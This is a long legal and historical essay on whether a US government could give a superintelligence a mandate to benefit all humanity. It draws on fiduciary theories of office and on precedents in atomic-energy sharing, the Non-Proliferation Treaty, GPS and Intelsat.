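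In *Faithful Execution and Article II*, Kent, Leib and Shugerman (2018) trace the language of faithful execution from medieval England to the drafting of the US Constitution. They found it in the oaths of even minor officials, such as weighers of bricks and inspectors of flax. They conclude that it required officeholders to act diligently, impartially and in good faith, not to misuse public money or take unauthorised profits, and not to exceed their authority. These requirements resemble the duties of a modern fiduciary, and they imply that presidents must use their powers for the public interest and not to enrich or protect themselves.

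The historical evidence is mostly about officials who served themselves, so it is less clear what the duty of faithful execution means for officials who want to serve foreigners. A president would plainly violate it by approving a humanity-wide mandate in return for a hotel licence abroad, but not by approving one because it would make other countries less likely to attack the project. The hard case is a president who approves the mandate out of concern for humanity, believing it will leave Americans worse off. Kent (2018), in *Faithful Execution of the Office and Laws*, writes that a president must take active steps to pursue the country's best interests, which this president would not be doing. But he also writes that officials must follow the lawmakers' intent in good faith, so if Congress had ordered a humanity-wide mandate, faithful execution would require the president to carry it out.

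Other scholars make stronger claims. Leib and Shugerman (2019) argue that a pardon is invalid if the president grants it for selfish reasons, because a fiduciary's core duty is loyalty to the beneficiaries. Bernick's *Faithful Execution Where Administrative Law Meets the Constitution* (2019) argues that judges should decide whether presidents have used their discretion faithfully. Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman treat the Constitution as a fiduciary document under which officials act for "We the People", according to Law & Liberty's *Getting to the Essence of the 1787 Document*. This version conflicts most with a mandate for all humanity, because the beneficiaries it names do not include foreigners.

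In 2020 Bray and Miller argued in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* that the approach gets both fiduciary law and constitutional law wrong. They point out that in 1789 there were separate rules for trustees, agents and others, with different remedies, but no general law of fiduciaries for the framers to borrow. They also think the theory is suspiciously convenient. During Barack Obama's presidency some scholars saw it as a way to strike down his health care law, and during Donald Trump's others saw it as a way to stop him from profiting from his office.

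Bray and Miller think philosophers were speaking metaphorically when they compared rulers to trustees. The word Plato used for his "guardians" is the one Homer used for sentries. Cicero wrote that governing should be like a guardian's care of a child. John Locke did call legislators' power fiduciary, but he left the people to judge whether legislators had broken their trust and to enforce it through elections or rebellion. In an 1882 case about the secretary of state for India, British judges likewise said that courts enforce ordinary trusts but not the "higher" trusts under which officials carry out public duties for the Crown.

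Bray and Miller have the stronger argument about enforcement, and Kent is cautious on the subject. He identifies impeachment as the remedy with a clear historical basis and concedes that courts would struggle to establish a president's motives. The two sides agree more about morality. Bray and Miller say that officials are morally obliged to govern in the interests of the polity, so on either view a president who knowingly sacrificed Americans to help foreigners would be open to moral criticism.

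But Americans may also want their government to help foreigners. A trustee can usually give trust money to charity if all the beneficiaries are adults and agree. A vote in Congress is the nearest political equivalent, but it is weaker because a majority can bind citizens who objected.

### A state whose leaders do swear to serve their own people

Germany's president, chancellor and ministers swear to devote themselves to the well-being of the German people, a promise American presidents don't make. But they also swear to do justice to everyone, and the German constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable and calling human rights the basis of peace and justice in the world. German lawyers generally think the oath affirms duties that officials already have, and nobody can sue a chancellor simply for breaking it.

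In some cases German judges have protected foreigners more than American judges do. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy and press freedom of foreigners abroad, in a case brought partly by foreign journalists. In 2025 it rejected a complaint by two Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike and who wanted Germany to stop the United States from using Ramstein air base for such attacks. But the court accepted that Germany can, in some circumstances, have a duty to protect foreigners abroad.

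German law is stricter about power sharing. In its 2009 ruling on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the German parliament must keep real responsibility for central matters such as the budget and the use of the army. A German government could probably train a superintelligence to count everyone's interests equally, but it would find it harder to give foreign governments permanent votes on how to use the system for defence.

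### Do states also hold power in trust for outsiders?

The Israeli international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti thinks every state owes something to the foreigners its decisions affect. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he writes that lawyers used to picture a state as a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts, but that it is now more like a small flat in a crowded tower that nobody can leave. His summary for an *AJIL Symposium* (2013) gives three grounds for the duty. People can't really govern themselves if foreign governments shape their lives without hearing them. A government that recognises everyone's equal worth must justify treating foreigners differently. And a state must be able to explain to everyone else why it alone controls part of an earth that belongs to all.

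The duties Benvenisti derives are modest. A state should consider foreigners' interests, let the people its policies affect be heard, and accommodate those interests when it loses nothing by doing so, or even at some loss to itself in a catastrophe. It may still give priority to its citizens. His theory therefore permits either a national or a humanity-wide mandate, within limits.

A superintelligence could make these modest duties much more demanding, because many of its products would be designs that cost almost nothing to copy. If the system invented a malaria drug that the builder would never sell in Malawi because patients there can't pay, giving Malawi the formula would cost the builder nothing, so Benvenisti's rule would require it. The rule would require much less if patients in the two countries were competing for the system's limited computing time.

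Equal treatment by a superintelligence would not be enough to satisfy Benvenisti. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he says his aim is to give outsiders an effective voice, and that taxing the rich to help the poor still treats the poor "as objects rather than as agents". A superintelligence that looked after Malawians well but answered only to Washington would be open to the same complaint.

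Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), argue that international law itself gives states their authority, on condition that they use it on behalf of everyone subject to it. A state's action is legitimate only if people could understand it as done in the name of those subject to it. Torture always fails this test, because nobody could torture people on their behalf, while health warnings on cigarettes pass. If a nation's system policed foreigners, the test would apply to them too, much as Blake's argument from coercion does. The test would apply much less if the nation only kept the system's profits at home.

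McCrudden (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, objects that Benvenisti gives little explanation of why people have equal moral worth, though the reason would help to determine what states owe them. He also sees no solid historical evidence that humanity ever gave states their territory to hold in trust. He worries that the duties Benvenisti proposes apply to all states equally, so that Haiti would owe them to the United States just as the United States would owe them to Haiti. The language of trusteeship adds to this worry, because empires used it to justify ruling conquered peoples. Benvenisti replies that these duties restrain powerful states and give foreigners a voice in those states' decisions, without letting anyone intervene abroad.

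McCrudden thinks ordinary reasons would do as well. States help others out of enlightened self-interest, because they promised to, or because they belong to the same community. A promise is the easiest of these to apply to superintelligence, since a government that signs a treaty to share benefits is bound by it whether or not it also has a duty to humanity.

Ethan Leib, who helped develop the fiduciary reading of the American presidency, and Stephen Galoob reject fiduciary theory as a justification of international law. They hold that fiduciaries, when they deliberate, must give weight to their beneficiaries' interests for their own sake. Criddle and Fox-Decent defend their theory against Leib and Galoob in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*. Tamrat (2017), reviewing *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, notes that states' pursuit of their own interests frustrates the book's ideals.

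International law gives some support to a mandate for all humanity. In 1905 a commission hearing a French railway company's claim against Venezuela held that a government's "first duty was to itself", but in its 2025 opinion on climate change the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, used the phrase "trustees of humanity". Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, thinks the opinion supports his theory in several respects, including its rejection of the view that states' responsibilities are purely domestic. But the court used the phrase in discussing what present generations owe to future ones, and its advisory opinions do not bind states, so nobody could rely on this one to make a government change a model specification.

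### Laws that promise to benefit everyone

Congress has already written the goal of benefiting all humanity into American law. In the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, which created NASA, it declared that activities in space should serve peaceful purposes "for the benefit of all mankind". The same act made American leadership in space one of NASA's aims and left military work to the Defense Department, and American spy satellites were photographing the Soviet Union by 1960.

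The two purposes coexisted in the Moon landings. In July 1969 the Apollo 11 astronauts left a plaque saying that they came in peace for all mankind, next to an American flag. That November Congress required crews on US-funded Moon landings to plant the American flag and no other, but added that this was not a claim to territory. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China without special clearance. None of this broke the 1958 declaration, which set a policy but gave foreigners no rights.

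Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states must explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and may not claim territory there or put nuclear weapons in orbit. Unlike the ban on claiming territory, the promise of benefits is not a definite rule. Before the Senate approved the treaty 88–0, its foreign relations committee recorded its understanding that the United States would still decide how to share the benefits of its own space programme. In 2015 Congress let American companies own and sell whatever they mine from asteroids.

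Foreign health programmes delivered far more, because Congress paid for them. In 2003 it authorised $15 billion over five years to fight HIV, tuberculosis and malaria abroad, partly because it feared that AIDS would destabilise whole countries. Americans still decided which countries and organisations got the money, and on what terms. One condition required groups receiving the money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that this violated the free speech of American groups. In 2020 it let the government impose the condition on their foreign affiliates, because foreign organisations abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Foreigners could benefit from the programme, but they could not hold it to the constitutional standards that protected Americans.

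A British case shows that courts can enforce a law meant to benefit foreigners if lawmakers give it a narrow enough purpose. Parliament had allowed ministers to spend aid money on promoting development in other countries. In 1991 the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, approved £234 million for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. His own officials thought it a bad investment, and Britain had been negotiating to sell Malaysia arms. A campaign group sued, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful because the project was economically unsound. The government then found the money elsewhere, but the court had stopped a minister from using the aid budget for something that didn't serve the people it was for.

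### One approval, three routes

Suppose the Energy Department is about to train a superintelligence and needs an official to approve a specification under which a Kenyan's interests count as much as an American's.

The official could approve a mandate for all humanity under the project's existing budget if the wording allowed it, since agencies may spend money only for the purposes Congress gave. If Congress paid for "research on advanced AI", the official could argue that choosing the system's goals is part of the research. If it paid for a system "to strengthen American security", giving everyone equal weight would be much harder to defend. Even with approval, income from the system would normally go to the Treasury, so the official couldn't share it with Kenyans. Because the decision would be so important, courts might also demand clearer permission from Congress, as the Supreme Court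 did in 2022 when it limited an agency's power to regulate power plants.

But someone would have to bring the case. Since 1923 the Supreme Court has generally refused to let taxpayers sue because they dislike how Congress spends their money, and members of Congress can rarely sue over a vote or a policy they oppose. A company that lost a contract because of the specification might have a better chance. The president could avoid the courts by immediately ordering a new specification, and the official's approval would then have no effect.

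A new statute would be firmer. Congress could order the department to give everyone equal weight except in defending the country, and no president could lawfully suspend the order, though a later one who disliked it could still neglect it. In August 2025, for example, President Trump moved to withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress could respond. Aid groups sued, but in September the Supreme Court let him withhold it while the case continued, because the 1974 law on withholding funds probably barred their suit. A statute on superintelligence would therefore need to say who may sue, and anyone suing would still have to show that the breach had harmed them.

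A treaty would give foreign governments a legal claim. The president would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, but not of the House of Representatives, although both houses would have to approve any funding. American courts often won't enforce a treaty unless Congress has passed a law to carry it out, and a later statute overrides an earlier treaty within the United States. Presidents have left treaties without asking Congress. When George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, 32 members of the House sued, and a judge dismissed the case. Other governments could take the United States to the International Court of Justice only if the United States had agreed to the court's jurisdiction, and it ended its general agreement in the 1980s.

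| Route | Who must agree | Who could sue | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing budget | The official and the official's superiors | Hardly anyone, except perhaps a company that lost money | A new order from the president |
| New statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses after a veto | People whom a breach harms, if the law lets them | Repeal, loss of funding or a president's neglect |
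| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators voting | In American courts, usually nobody without a further statute | Withdrawal or a conflicting statute |

Foreigners would be in a weak position under all three, because they could benefit from the specification for years and still be unable to prevent a change to it. Wanting the system to put them first would not be enough for most Americans to stop the specification in court.

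### When the real objection is political

An official who says the law forbids a mandate for all humanity should be able to name the law, such as the duty to protect the states against invasion or the terms of an appropriation. Otherwise the official probably means that voters would punish the government. That prediction may be a good reason not to approve the specification, but Congress can decide to take the risk.

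The Panama Canal treaties show the difference. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter agreed to give Panama the canal, which the United States had built and still ran. Sixty members of the House argued in court that he couldn't give away federal property without the House's consent, but in 1978 an appeals court ruled that a treaty was enough. The Senate approved the two treaties that March and April, each by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed. Many Americans were furious, and Ronald Reagan attacked the treaties for years. Several senators who had voted for them lost their seats in the next two elections, though inflation and other issues hurt them too. Reagan won the presidency in 1980 but left the treaties in force, and Panama took control of the canal at the end of 1999.

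## What became of the promises to share atomic energy?

During the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt twice made agreements with Britain about atomic energy that neither country's legislature saw. They therefore lacked even the weak protection that a statute or treaty gives foreigners, and Congress passed a law against sharing without knowing about the agreements.

### Promises to Britain

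Britain started ahead. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists explained how to build a uranium bomb, and Roosevelt later proposed a joint project. British officials thought their science was better and showed little interest, according to Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later the Americans had the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned the prime minister, Winston Churchill, that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists into their project.

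Churchill and Roosevelt set the terms for sharing atomic work in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information freely, but a joint committee would decide what to share about building large plants. Churchill gave up any claim to industrial gains after the war beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". The stated purpose of the exchange was to finish the bomb quickly, so Britain had no clear right to information once the war was over.

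In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two men went further and agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat until both countries agreed to end it. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), is usually called the Hyde Park memorandum. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project.) Roosevelt and Churchill also rejected the physicist Niels Bohr's suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb and seek an agreement to control it.

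Brown writes that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the memorandum. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials at first couldn't find their copy. Churchill lost an election that July, so within a year neither man was in office. Churchill had been nearly as secretive. According to Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates, he accepted in the House of Commons in 1954 that his War Cabinet had known an agreement existed but not what was in it.

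In November 1945 President Harry Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought it entitled Britain to American help with its own reactors. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department summary by Arneson, Truman replied that it covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American negotiators also worried that they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, and that publicity might harm the talks there on controlling the bomb. By April 1946 the two sides were deadlocked.

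Congress then made cooperation nearly impossible. Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the title of the relevant section soon changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August. It barred officials from sharing information about industrial uses with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Passing on restricted data could carry the death penalty.

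### Who in Congress knew?

A few congressional leaders had known since 1944 that the army was building a bomb, because they had to fund it. But McMahon said in 1952 that nobody had told him or his committee about the agreements with Britain when they wrote the law. According to *Atomic Shield*, an official history by Hewlett and Duncan, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first heard of the agreements in May 1947. The members learned on 5 May that half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain. A week later Dean Acheson of the State Department told them that the United States had promised not to use the bomb without British consent. Two leading Republican senators, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, were outraged.

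Churchill showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement in January 1952. After McMahon had died, Churchill told the Commons that McMahon had replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." Churchill was trying to blame Attlee's government for losing the partnership. According to Hansard, Attlee answered that he could hardly have known that Truman's government had not told its own senators about the agreement.

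The senators' reaction in 1947 makes McMahon's remark doubtful. Once Hickenlooper and Vandenberg knew about the promises, they wanted to get out of them, and suggested making Britain surrender its Congo ore in return for economic aid. If Truman had disclosed the agreements in 1946, Congress might have made an exception for Britain or openly cancelled the agreements, but Britain would at least have known sooner whether it could rely on them.

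### What Britain had to bargain with

Britain got some cooperation back because it had uranium. In 1947 American plants couldn't run at full capacity without the ore that Britain had stored or was due to receive. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted about the bomb and let the United States have all of the Congo's ore for two years, along with part of the British stockpile. In return, the American, British and Canadian governments would exchange information in nine fields, as far as their laws allowed. They recorded the deal in a committee's minutes so that they wouldn't have to register it with the United Nations.

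This time American officials told the Joint Committee. The State Department's Robert Lovett reported that the terms on information seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" and said, "We stand to learn more than we give" (Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). The exchange ran into trouble within months, when visiting American engineers found that Britain had designed its planned reactors mainly to make plutonium. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission objected to helping Britain produce weapons. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had worked on the American bomb, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

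Meanwhile, a small group of British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin said that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and alarmed Americans saw more value in a capable ally. Congress amended the law in 1958 to let the government share weapons information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The two countries signed a defence agreement that July, and it is still in force.

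So Britain recovered the partnership largely because it had become able to manage without it. The wartime promises seem to have helped little. According to MacArthur's *Points which UK May Raise at Bermuda regarding Atomic Energy Questions*, even the British ambassador, Sir Roger Makins, privately thought in 1953 that the promises had obviously been for the duration of the war, though Churchill was still bitter that the Americans had gone back on them.

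### The Baruch Plan

While the United States was withdrawing cooperation from Britain, it was offering to give up its monopoly to an international body. The offer began with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write the report, which argued that inspectors could not reliably stop a government that ran its own uranium plants from secretly making bombs.

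The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving nations with safer work such as medical research. Inspectors would not have to guess what a government meant to do with a uranium mine, because having one would break the rules. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants too. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages, and could still make bombs when the authority began work.

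Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added the requirements that violators face certain punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect them. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order, banning atomic weapons before setting up international controls.

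| | American plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | An international authority, inspections and penalties | A treaty banning the bomb |
| American bombs | The United States stops making them and disposes of its stock once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Mines and plants | The authority owns or manages the dangerous ones | Each nation keeps its own; from June 1947, the Soviets offered to let inspectors visit them |
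| Veto over punishment | None | Each permanent member keeps it |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were making some. Each government feared that the other would stop before completing its part. Even if both had completed theirs, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb.

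The veto made agreement harder. The Soviet Union had few friends in the United Nations, so it expected an authority run by majority vote to side with Washington. In December 1946 the United Nations commission on atomic energy approved the main American terms by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the approval meant little without Soviet consent. When the Soviets offered limited inspections in June 1947, an Australian delegate said the same proposals might have looked hopeful a year earlier. The commission reported an impasse in May 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

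Better terms might not have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and many historians doubt that he would have stopped for any treaty the Americans could have accepted. But American officials weren't sure they could deliver their side. Hewlett and Duncan describe meetings in September 1947 at which the navy's John Sullivan couldn't see how the Senate would ratify such a treaty. James Forrestal, about to become defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if the Russians suddenly accepted.

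The Soviets had other reasons for doubt. The Senate had passed McMahon's secrecy bill two weeks before Baruch's speech, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific the following month.

### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest offer to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. He didn't ask anyone to disarm or open their territory first. In his diary he wrote that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position.

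In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let officials supply reactors, fuel and training to countries that signed an agreement not to use them for weapons. Dozens of countries signed. The United States kept back its weapon designs, its uranium enrichment methods and nearly all of its stockpile. Churchill felt vindicated, and told the Commons that the commercial benefits he had left to the president in 1943 were now available to the whole world.

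The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote and inspect peaceful uses of atomic energy. It never became the large uranium bank that Eisenhower had described. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of the uranium used in reactors and bombs, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but most countries preferred to buy directly from the United States. This suited the United States because it could choose its customers and set the conditions.

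Critics say the programme helped some countries towards the bomb. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA had no right to inspect the reactor. In 1974 India exploded a device made with the reactor's plutonium and called the test peaceful. India might have built a device without this help, but it would probably have taken longer.

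Political scientists disagree about how common such cases are. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, partly because they had more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be right, since Fuhrmann counted many kinds of help and Miller looked at power programmes. Countries could also buy from suppliers that set looser conditions, as Israel did when France built its reactor at Dimona.

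### The treaty bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this practice into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. Under Article IV they kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members agreed to allow "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

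The treaty doesn't set how much anyone must share, and suppliers have read Article IV narrowly. After India's test, the main exporters formed a group that agreed to hold back technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel, because both can produce material for bombs. Many poorer countries complained that this broke the promise. The exporters replied that Article IV protects only peaceful programmes and doesn't require anyone to sell a particular machine.

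Public promises could fail too. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. In 1978 Congress banned such exports to countries that didn't allow inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and applied the rule to existing agreements. India refused the inspections, and in 1982 France took over as supplier. In 2008 Congress approved new nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still had its bombs. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for technology could reasonably feel that India had got a better deal.

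The treaty has nevertheless had considerable success. President John Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The offer of technology was only part of the reason, since American alliances and threats of sanctions also helped. The nuclear powers have cut their combined stockpiles from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five recognized by the treaty has given up its weapons.

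### What carries over to superintelligence?

A president could secretly offer foreign governments a share in a superintelligence, as Roosevelt did with atomic energy, and a successor or Congress could end the arrangement as easily as they did then. Telling legislators early would reveal whether they would support the promise. A statute would help more, as it did in 1954 and 1958, but a later Congress can change the terms, as happened with Tarapur.

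The order of steps also matters, because a rival is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors while the leader keeps sole control of the system. Smaller, simultaneous steps could reduce the risk to each side. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles in parallel over three years, with inspectors watching from the start. But by then both had enough other weapons to survive being cheated.

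Atomic energy was in one respect easier to share safely than a superintelligence would be. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium, so exporters could sell the fuel and withhold the most dangerous equipment. By contrast, someone who can question a superintelligence freely might get both a medicine and a weapon from it. Its owner could let foreigners use it only remotely and refuse military requests, but could then cut them off at any time. A stolen copy would be harder to control than stolen uranium, since thieves could copy it again at almost no cost.

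In 1946 the American government also owned the bomb, the plants and the uranium, whereas private companies now own the leading AI models. A president who promised other countries access to those models would need the companies' agreement or a law to compel them.

The greatest difference between atomic energy and superintelligence may be that countries disappointed by the atomic promises had other options. Britain could build its own bomb, the Soviet Union could refuse Baruch's terms, and India could buy French fuel. If superintelligence gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, that state could prevent others from building their own, leaving them no other supplier. It would then have little to lose by breaking its promises.

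## Which other national technologies were opened to the world, and what did the builder keep?

The United States opened some technologies much further than it did atomic energy. Anyone with a cheap receiver can use its navigation satellites, and anyone can join the internet, which grew out of a Pentagon project. But the United States always kept something for itself, and what it kept largely explains how other countries responded. By contrast, countries that paid for the Covid-19 vaccines mostly served their own people first.

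### Satellite navigation

The US Defense Department paid for the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of at least 24 satellites that broadcast the time and their own orbits. A receiver that picks up four of them can calculate where it is.

The Pentagon was planning for civilian use of GPS by the early 1970s, although many histories credit President Ronald Reagan with opening it to civilians. In 1973 the Pentagon told the designers to consider civilian needs, and its 1974 plan promised civilians a signal "in the clear", according to The Space Review. In 1983 a Pentagon official announced that civilian receivers would be accurate to 100 metres, according to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995). Two months later, on 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet military facilities, killing all 269 people on board. Fifteen days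 after the attack, the White House (1983) offered GPS to civilian aircraft once the system was operational, which it expected in 1988. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst and former air force officer, found no record that the offer changed any policy. The offer still had an effect, because officials cited it for years afterwards when civilian agencies and the armed forces argued about GPS.

From March 1990 the American armed forces added errors to the civilian GPS signal, mainly by varying the satellites' clocks, so that enemies couldn't use it for accurate attacks. Military receivers could remove the errors. Hein writes in *Inside Galileo* that the United States degraded the signal this way during the 1991 Gulf War. But according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, an American government document, it turned the errors off in September 1990 for the war and restored them in July 1991. The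 American account is more plausible, since the army was short of military receivers and had bought thousands of civilian ones.

The errors the Pentagon added to GPS annoyed American civilians as much as foreigners. The Transportation Department, which wanted GPS for air traffic, developed a system that corrected them over the United States. In 1996 President Bill Clinton promised to end the errors within ten years, which gave the Pentagon time to find other ways of denying GPS to enemies. The errors ended at midnight on 1 May 2000. Officials expected civilian readings to be accurate to within 20 metres, instead of 100, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. The improvement was greater. At a station in Kentucky, 95% of readings fell within a radius of 45.0 metres the day before the change and 6.3 metres the day after, according to *Data From the First Week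 Without Selective Availability*.

In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) promised to keep the service free for the whole world, but said the United States could now deny GPS signals to a single region when its security was threatened. The United States also kept the satellites and a separate encrypted signal for its armed forces. In 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the equipment for adding errors to the public signal, according to its page on *Selective Availability*, which made part of the promise harder to break.

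Clinton's officials had another reason to be generous. They hoped that if GPS was free and accurate enough, no other country would bother to build a competitor, and everyone would depend on a system that the American military controlled. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) had warned in *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND Corporation study, that the United States would lose the economic and diplomatic benefits of GPS if it was an unreliable provider.

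The plan to prevent competitors failed. Europe had tried to join in running GPS, but the United States had refused, mainly for military reasons. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) therefore proposed a separate system. The Commission also feared that Americans might charge for GPS once Europeans depended on it, and it wanted European companies to compete in a market that it thought could reach €40 billion a year by 2005. The United States gave civilians the accurate signal 15 months after this proposal, but Europe went ahead with its own system.

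Galileo's planners then proposed broadcasting its protected signal on top of a new American military signal, so that the United States couldn't jam Galileo's signal without jamming its own. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers asking them to help change the plan. The EU's transport commissioner complained publicly about American pressure, according to SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europe could become a "vassal" (Agence Europe, 2001). European ministers approved Galileo the following March. Weeden thinks American pressure made them more determined.

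China also built its own system, BeiDou. According to Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a retired Chinese officer traced it to an "unforgettable humiliation" in 1996, when China was testing missiles near Taiwan. The South China Morning Post later reported that two missiles had disappeared from China's tracking system and that some people suspected the Americans had disrupted GPS. Nobody has proved this, but Chinese officers argued that their country needed its own satellites because Washington could cut off its access to GPS.

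In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make their civilian signals work together, keep an open service free, and move Galileo's protected signal so it would not overlap the American military one. Modern phones use several countries' satellites at once, which makes them more accurate for everyone. Americans benefited greatly from opening GPS. A study for a federal agency roughly estimated the gains to the United States alone at more than $1.4 trillion by 2017. The United States lost its monopoly, however, and in 2024 an official advisory board warned that Galileo and BeiDou offered some services more advanced than those of GPS.

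### Communications satellites

The United States shared control of communications satellites from the beginning, which it never did with GPS. Its government had funded much of the early research and had the only Western rockets that could launch the satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, and in 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites jointly. Each member contributed capital and paid for what it used.

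Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States didn't build a satellite network alone, although it could have. President John Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and his government wanted to bring satellites to developing countries before the Soviet Union did. The likely alternative was a network owned by AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which would have served mostly rich countries. The system also needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree to reserve radio frequencies for it.

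European governments thought about threatening to build a rival but lacked the technology, so they accepted terms that favoured the United States. In return, the Americans promised to renegotiate, and talks began in 1969. The two agreements differed considerably:

| | Interim agreement (1964) | Permanent agreement (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, and never less than 50.5% | 40% at most |
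| Who managed the satellites | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after a set procedure |

Even under the first agreement, the Americans needed another 12.5% of the votes for important decisions. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If members were deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

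The United States gave up long-term influence over Intelsat in exchange for a quick start and control of the early choices, the most important of which was the type of satellite. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations to track them across the sky. The government wanted and got geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and suited both poor countries and the army. The armed forces also built their own satellites for secret messages. Intelsat covered the whole world in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

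The Soviet Union founded a rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Western Europe was a more serious competitor. France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974, and the United States would provide one only if they didn't use the satellite commercially. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Europe opened its own satellite network in the early 1980s, and Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat in 1984. Undersea fibre-optic cables then took much of Intelsat's telephone business. In 2001 the member governments turned Intelsat into a private company.

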